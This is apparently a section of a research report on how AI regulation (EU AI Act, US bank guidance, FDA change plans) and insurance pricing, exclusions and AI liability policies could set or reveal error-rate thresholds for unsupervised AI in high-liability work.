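Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used to decide who gets a loan or a job interview, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. The article sets no minimum, but providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must choose a measure of accuracy and state the level in the instructions. A lender's software could therefore be lawful at 90% accuracy if that was appropriate for its purpose, and customers could hold the provider to the stated figure.

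Another article requires that people be able to oversee and stop a high-risk system. For most uses, it doesn't require them to approve each output, so the Act doesn't rule out unsupervised use.

Technical standards are supposed to make "appropriate" more precise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows an officially recognised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on ten subjects, including accuracy and robustness, but most are late.

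| Subject | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Adopted in July, in force since October 14 |
| Risk management | In development in July |
| Human oversight | In development in July |
| Measuring the accuracy of computer vision | In development in July |
| Measuring the accuracy of language systems | In development in July, at international level |
| Assessing conformity | In development in July |

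The dates for the quality management standard are from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and the rest of the table follows Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The only finished standard in the table covers how a company organises its work. The titles of the two accuracy standards refer to "evaluation methods", so they will probably explain how to measure accuracy but not set how accurate a system must be.

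The standards bodies have tried to go faster. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, under exceptional measures from October 2025, they can skip the final vote on a draft that does well in its public consultation. They leave any remaining comments for the next version.

European Union lawmakers also gave companies more time, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late standards as one reason. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

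### Bank models in the United States

American bank regulators issued guidance in 2011 on "model risk", the risk of losses from relying on a faulty model, and replaced it on April 17, 2026. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, recommends that banks test a model before first using it, compare its outputs with what later happens, and investigate when the errors exceed thresholds the bank has set. Two banks can therefore set different thresholds for the same model. The guidance also recommends that banks validate models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

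The guidance on model risk management isn't binding, and examiners won't criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which includes most of the systems that might take over a bank employee's work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued an accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), which explains that these technologies are new and changing quickly.

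The OCC partly filled this gap in November with an examiner framework that calls AI "Super Intelligence", after a presidential order. The OCC (2026) suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. By its reasoning, a basic program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Banks may also monitor rare, harmful events separately from average performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But the framework creates no binding standards either.

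### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators have to deal with software that changes after approval. A law passed in late 2022 lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what new risks the changes could bring. If a later change follows the plan and passes the tests, the manufacturer can release it without applying again.

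Suppose a company wants to retrain its eye-screening AI every year. Its plan might require the company to show that each version detects more than 85% of cases. If the new version really detects 90%, the company needs about 280 patients with the disease for an 80% chance of proving that it exceeds 85% at the usual 95% confidence level. At the rate of disease in the IDx-DR trial, that means examining nearly 1,200 people. The company could save money by testing every version on the same stored images, but after a few rounds its developers might be fitting the software to those images.

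A plan has to be specific, and the device must keep its intended use. A plan could cover retraining on images from a new camera. Replacing the language model inside a prescribing service with a different company's model would be harder to describe in advance, because nobody would know which errors the new model would make.

### Proof, updates and withdrawal

The rules differ on who must prove the system is good enough, what happens when it changes, and what can end its use.

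| Rule | Who has to prove what | After an update | What can end its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation target | The manufacturer convinces the regulator before service | Significant design changes need new approval | The regulator finds an unsafe condition and orders a fix or grounds the aircraft |
| Automated Vehicles Act | The developer convinces the government before authorisation | The conditions of each authorisation can cover updates | The car no longer passes the self-driving test, or the company breaks a condition |
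| EU AI Act | The provider, which for many uses assesses itself | A substantial change requires a new assessment | A national authority finds a breach or a serious risk and orders withdrawal |
| US bank guidance | The bank satisfies itself, and examiners may look | The bank decides what to retest | There is no approval to withdraw, but regulators can act on unsafe practices |
| FDA change plan | The manufacturer convinces the FDA | Approval survives if the change follows the plan | The company departs from the plan, or the FDA finds the device unsafe |

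Under EU rules, if a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider described at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption gives some companies a reason to keep an old model in service after a more reliable one is available.

A system updated under an approved change plan keeps its legal approval, but its count of error-free cases still restarts. The plan's tests can show that the new version isn't much worse on common errors, but they will seldom include enough cases to show this for rare ones.

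### Numbers or process

A numerical threshold gives a company a target and lets outsiders check the result. Two regulators who look at the same test should reach the same decision, and a forecaster can compare the threshold with the trend in reliability. Princeton researchers recommend that organisations set reliability thresholds before agents leave testing, with stricter ones for agents that handle money. They cite IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that permits a lower chance of failure where a failure would do more harm. For safety systems that act only when needed, the two strictest of its four levels cover reliability from 99.9% to 99.999%, the same range the researchers want for autonomous high-stakes work.

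Companies can game a numerical standard by choosing easy cases, picking agreeable reviewers, or testing repeatedly until something passes. If a version just below the standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a company tests 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Regulators can prevent this by requiring companies to register every attempt and use new cases each time.

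A threshold can also be wrong because someone misjudged the severity of the failure. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing had classed an unintended activation of its MCAS flight-control software in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly correct it. Regulators allow a major failure to be 10,000 times as likely as a catastrophic one. A firm that sets a lenient threshold for its AI because it expects a reviewer to catch the mistakes is making a similar assumption.

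Process rules can expose problems that no test would reveal. A reviewer who asked which records Utah's renewal software can't see would learn about the missing hospital notes at once, even if the agreement rate stayed at 100%. Process rules also work before there is enough data to calculate a rate. But a company can complete all the paperwork for a system that makes too many errors, and documents are easier to inspect than results. American bank regulators have moved to reduce the emphasis on paperwork. Under an August 2026 rule, examiners are to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies and documentation (OCC, 2026).

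Numerical limits make the most sense for errors that are common enough to count, as long as each level of severity has its own limit. When errors are too rare to count, a numerical limit mostly restates the goal, so regulators have to judge the system's design and the people who built it. Most high-liability office work has both kinds of error. For example, a regulator of prescription renewals could set a maximum rate for missed blood tests, which would show up within months, and require a fixed rule that blocks rare, potentially fatal drug combinations.

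### Forecasting a date from the rules

A numerical rule is the most useful kind for forecasters, but they need to account for the test as well as the threshold. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, a system's error rate is now 0.8%, and the rate halves every year. The system reaches the limit in three years. If it must complete 3,000 cases without an error, its chance of passing is only 5% in year three and rises to 69% in year six. If the regulator instead allows up to two errors in 6,300 cases, the chance is already 79% in year five. The design of the test moves the likely date by more than a year. For aviation's target, a trend in error rates is nearly useless, because approval depends on when regulators accept a method of arguing that a learned system is safe.

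Under a parity rule, the date of authorisation depends on the official timetable and on how regulators define the competent person. Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024 and expects the full framework to be in place about three and a half years later, so faster technical progress would do little to bring widespread authorisation forward from late 2027. After that, the date could move either way if ministers interpret "careful and competent" more strictly or more leniently than the draft suggests.

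Process rules often have no approval date to predict. Europe's stand-alone high-risk systems must meet Article 15 from December 2027, but many companies can lawfully sell them before then. The postponement gave those companies more time to sell without meeting the requirement, so it eased deployment rather than delaying it. In American banking, each bank decides when a system is good enough, so its own thresholds and losses are better evidence for a forecast than the guidance. For medical devices with a change plan, the first approval is the slow step, and later versions within the plan can follow as fast as the manufacturer can test them.

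## Insurance exclusions, prices and guarantees

Unlike a regulator that allows AI to work unsupervised, an insurer that covers the AI has to pay for the AI's mistakes. The insurer therefore needs to estimate how often mistakes will lead to claims and how much the claims will cost.

### How an insurer sets a price

An insurer sets a premium by multiplying the number of claims it expects (frequency) by their average cost (severity), then adding its expenses and a margin in case the estimate is wrong.

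premium = (claims per year × average cost of a claim) + expenses + margin for uncertainty

Suppose an AI service renews 100,000 prescriptions a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong, or 500 errors. If one error in 500 leads to a successful claim and the average claim costs $200,000, the insurer expects to pay $200,000 a year. Adding $100,000 for expenses and margin brings the premium to $300,000, or $3 a renewal. To set this price, the insurer needs to know both the error rate and the share of errors that turn into claims, and no benchmark measures that share.

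Decades of claims against doctors and drivers supply these numbers for human work, but AI has almost no such history. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) lists AI losses ranging from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to a $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic. It attributes them all to AI generating false content, but the Anthropic case concerned copyright, and another loss was a fraud that used faked video. There is therefore even less evidence on what a wrong answer costs than the list suggests.

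AI products also change quickly. If the prescribing service replaces its model halfway through a one-year policy, the insurer will be covering a system it has never assessed.

The client also usually knows more about its AI than the insurer does. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance think tank, found that firms tended to be more interested in AI cover if they used generative AI heavily or had already experienced a serious incident. If those firms buy most of the policies, a premium based on the average firm's risk will be too low.

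### Why a low error rate is not enough

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of making a $1 million claim in any given year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, whether the claims are independent or all come at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer will have about ten in a typical year, and $20 million would cover every claim in about 99.8% of years. If all the clients use one AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99% of years and $1 billion in the other 1%. An insurer holding less than $1 billion could not pay every claim in full in a year when the model failed.

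That money is expensive to hold because investors want a return on it. The table assumes a 10% annual return on whatever the insurer holds beyond its expected claims, and it leaves out other expenses.

| | Independent claims | All clients fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money the insurer holds | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Premium per client | $11,000 | $109,000 |
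| Premium if the chance of a claim falls to 0.1% | $1,400 | $100,900 |

Cutting the chance of a claim by 90% lowers the premium by 87% if claims are independent, but by only about 7% if they all occur together. An AI whose errors occur together could therefore make fewer of them than human doctors, whose mistakes are mostly independent, and still be harder to insure.

Real AI failures would fall between these extremes, because clients give the same model different instructions and records. An insurer can also spread its risk across models. If the 1,000 clients were divided equally among 20 models that failed independently, $100 million would be enough in about 99.9% of years. But most firms build on a handful of models. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could bear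 a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's mistake.

Researchers disagree about whether AI errors are insurable. The Geneva Association identifies the main obstacles as the largest possible loss, the size of the average loss and the client having better information than the insurer. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rates hallucination as insurable by all six of its criteria, including independence. It treats the failure of a shared model as a separate risk, which fails the independence test. An insurer can't always tell the two risks apart in advance, because a model that invents a drug interaction for one patient may be about to do the same for thousands.

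### What the exclusions remove

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover its errors by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers have begun to end this default cover with exclusions, which are clauses that remove a named kind of loss from a policy. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard wordings for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions in January 2026.

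| Exclusion | Policy | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
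| W. R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability | Claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |

Verisk defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big “I”, an association of insurance agents. That definition covers almost any chatbot or agent, but it is less clear whether it covers IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, which only refers patients or clears them.

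The phrase "arising out of" is also broad. According to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), a contractor who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job, even after doing the rest of the work without AI. The wording applies equally to a system that is wrong 20% of the time and one that is wrong 0.01% of the time, whether or not a person has checked the output.

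Verisk's forms matter less to high-liability office work than their publicity suggests, because they apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover injuries and damaged property. Those policies would not normally cover a refund that a chatbot wrongly promises, and lawyers and doctors usually buy separate cover for professional mistakes. Berkley's exclusion is a bigger threat to professionals because it applies to errors and omissions policies, which cover faulty professional work.

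AIG and Great American also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from coverage. The Decoder reports that AIG told the Illinois regulator that claims were likely to increase. Allen adds that AIG has no current plans to use its exclusion.

### Filed, approved and used

American insurers generally have to file a new exclusion with each state's regulator before using it in standard policies. Most published figures count these filings, not the policies that contain the exclusion.

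Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, found 4,078 state filing records of generative AI exclusions up to July 31, 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force, meaning insurers could use them. A single insurer may account for many records. If each form in each state counts as one record, an insurer that files all three Verisk forms in 49 states creates 147 records, and 28 such insurers would account for the total. Allen counts more than 60 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026.

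Regulators have rarely refused AI exclusions. They approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings, found that regulators had approved just over 41% and refused less than 1%, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Its data end on April 21, so many of the remaining filings were probably still pending. Regulators often objected because a clause was too broad or didn't define generative AI. Their approval therefore shows that they found the wording acceptable, and is only weak evidence of how reliable AI is.

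Nobody seems to know how many policies contain the exclusions. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), published in July, reports that Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The headline of Rosanes (2026), published in September, is *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, but the figure in the text, 2,369, is the number of filing records, not policies. A founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance and stood to gain from the gap in cover, had predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately, but there is no evidence that they did.

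Insurers have good reasons to file an exclusion and not use it. They may want it ready in case claims rise, or for a few risky clients, and a broad exclusion could drive customers to a competitor. But a count of exclusions would miss some lost cover. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes how insurers can also narrow cover by changing a policy's definitions. Some cap payments for AI losses below the policy's overall limit, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

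Insurers are also acting before many claims have arrived. Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that in October the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh described "very limited claim activity to date". Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports a Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals had clients with AI-related losses. Both can be true, because one professional may have hundreds of clients and need only one with a loss to answer yes.

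### The cover on offer

There is a small market for insurance policies that explicitly cover AI errors. Leung and colleagues catalogued these products, relying mostly on sellers' public statements. They warn that even if a product page mentions hallucinations, the policy may not pay for a particular one.

| Product | Check before cover | What it is meant to pay for | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | Munich Re has itself evaluated at least one insured tool | AI that performs worse than its seller guaranteed | None given by Leung and colleagues |
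| Armilla's AI liability policy | Specialist insurers evaluate models, according to Armilla | Liability for model errors, including hallucinations | $25 million |
| AIUC's AI liability policy | An audit against the AIUC-1 standard | Liability when an AI agent fails | $50 million |
| Testudo's AI liability policy | No "invasive, time-consuming audits" | Other people's losses from AI output, including those from negligent errors | None given by Leung and colleagues |

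Munich Re, a German insurer and reinsurer, has sold aiSure since 2018. The policy covers what an AI's seller owes its customers if the AI performs worse than the seller guaranteed. Suppose the seller of a document checker guarantees an error rate of at most 1% and promises $500 for every error above that. If the checker gets 700 of 50,000 documents wrong, 200 more than the guarantee allows, the seller owes $100,000 and claims it from Munich Re. Nobody has to sue or prove carelessness. The guarantee can also cover model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real cases diverge from the training data.

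Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025 with backing from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and raised the coverage limit to $25 million in January 2026. Armilla's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* reports that specialist insurers evaluate models before they confirm coverage. This description comes from a company that sells the insurance, and it doesn't include the score a model needs to qualify.

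The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links its insurance to its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1. This gives clients a reason to pass the audit, and the insurer could learn more from it than from a questionnaire. But AIUC, Armilla and Testudo write policies as agents for other insurers, which bear most of the losses. An insurance agent earning commission on each sale may be less strict than one risking its own money.

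Leung and colleagues don't give a maximum error rate for any of these products, so we can't tell from the fact that a system is insured whether it is wrong in 1% of cases or 0.01%. The coverage limits don't show the error rate either, because an insurer may set them low for fear of many claims at once, even if it thinks each client's AI is very accurate.

Specialist insurers at Lloyd's also often decline language-model risks as too unpredictable to price, Ropes & Gray reports. Firms can't rely on the model's developer to cover their losses instead. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, according to Allen. A clinic that paid OpenAI $20,000 over that period and faced a $1 million claim could recover at most $20,000 from it. OpenAI, Anthropic and some other developers protect customers against intellectual property claims,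 but not against claims for injuries caused by their models' mistakes.

### Reading an error rate from a premium

Insurers have a stronger reason than most forecasters to be accurate about AI, because they lose money if they are too optimistic and customers if they are too pessimistic. LawAI, a legal research group, adds that insurers profit from reducing risk once they have sold a policy, which gives them a reason to monitor their clients. Swiss Re's comparison of Waymo's insurance claims with those of human drivers shows how useful claims data can be once a service has a long record.

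It is difficult to infer an error rate from a premium, though, because the answer depends on how many errors lead to claims. Suppose a forecaster learns that the prescribing service pays $300,000 a year for 100,000 renewals, and correctly guesses that the insurer expects one claim of $200,000. If one error in 500 leads to a claim, the error rate is 0.5%. If one in 100 does, the rate is 0.1%, and if one in 2,000 does, it is 2%, so the same premium fits error rates that differ by a factor of 20.

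Changes in the premium are also hard to interpret. It might fall because the AI has improved, the insurer has enough data to reduce its margin, or a competitor is offering cheaper cover. According to PYMNTS, premiums for stand-alone AI policies run from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand, for limits of $2 million to $50 million. A forecaster can learn very little from that range without knowing what each client's AI does and how often.

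Most of these policies probably run for about a year, like other business insurance, so even a perfectly accurate premium would be a forecast for only the next 12 months. It wouldn't show whether the error rate will reach a threshold in 2030. A series of premiums for the same job, volume and coverage limit could show a trend, but the market is too new for such a series to exist.

### Exclusions as forecasts

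Exclusions are a weaker signal than premiums because in most cases the insurer hasn't estimated an error rate. According to Allen, the broker Lockton Re concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the Lloyd's market in 2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion, not data.

A few exclusions cite measurements. Some policies for architects and engineers exclude AI-generated drawings and specifications, and Leung and colleagues found that these exclusions cite Stanford hallucination rates of 20% to 33% and 58% to 88%. But those rates come from research on legal and general-purpose AI, so they are poor evidence about errors in engineering drawings. Newer models may also do much better.

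Insurers also copy each other. Seven of them made more than 60% of the generative AI filings that Insuraviews examined, and its presenters attributed the pattern partly to ISO's influence. Thousands of filings may therefore reflect only a few independent judgements. The number of filings could rise sharply next year because more insurers adopt the same form, even if AI makes fewer mistakes.

Many of the lawsuits that worry insurers have little to do with accuracy. A Gallagher study found that American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025. About a third of the cases concerned patents, copyright or privacy, according to Insurance Journal. An AI that never made a factual mistake could still reproduce a copyrighted article. Under Berkley's wording, a client could even lose cover when someone merely alleges that the client used AI.

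The absence of an exclusion is no better evidence that AI is reliable, because the insurer may not have considered AI at all. AIUC estimated in July that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that don't mention AI and weren't priced for it. AIUC sells the alternative, so it has a reason to overstate the figure, but its point agrees with Lockton Re's.

Insurance terms are better evidence of whether AI will be accepted than of whether it is reliable, since a firm that can't get cover may decide not to use AI unsupervised even if the AI's error rate is low. A policy for a supervised pilot, such as Doctronic's, is only weak evidence that unsupervised use will be accepted.

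Cyber insurance suggests that acceptance could take a long time. Insurers sold the first narrow policies in the late 1990s, but Allen says the market matured only after the large data breaches of 2013 to 2017, which gave insurers years of losses to price from. Lyons thinks AI is following the same pattern faster. According to Allen, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. If AI insurers do the same, cover could become common before anyone has shown that the insured systems are reliable.

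Insuraviews expects insurers to start restoring cover for AI use that clients disclose and auditors can check. If an insurer made that cover depend on a tested error rate, the rate it chose would be better evidence of a deployment threshold than anything in the current filings.
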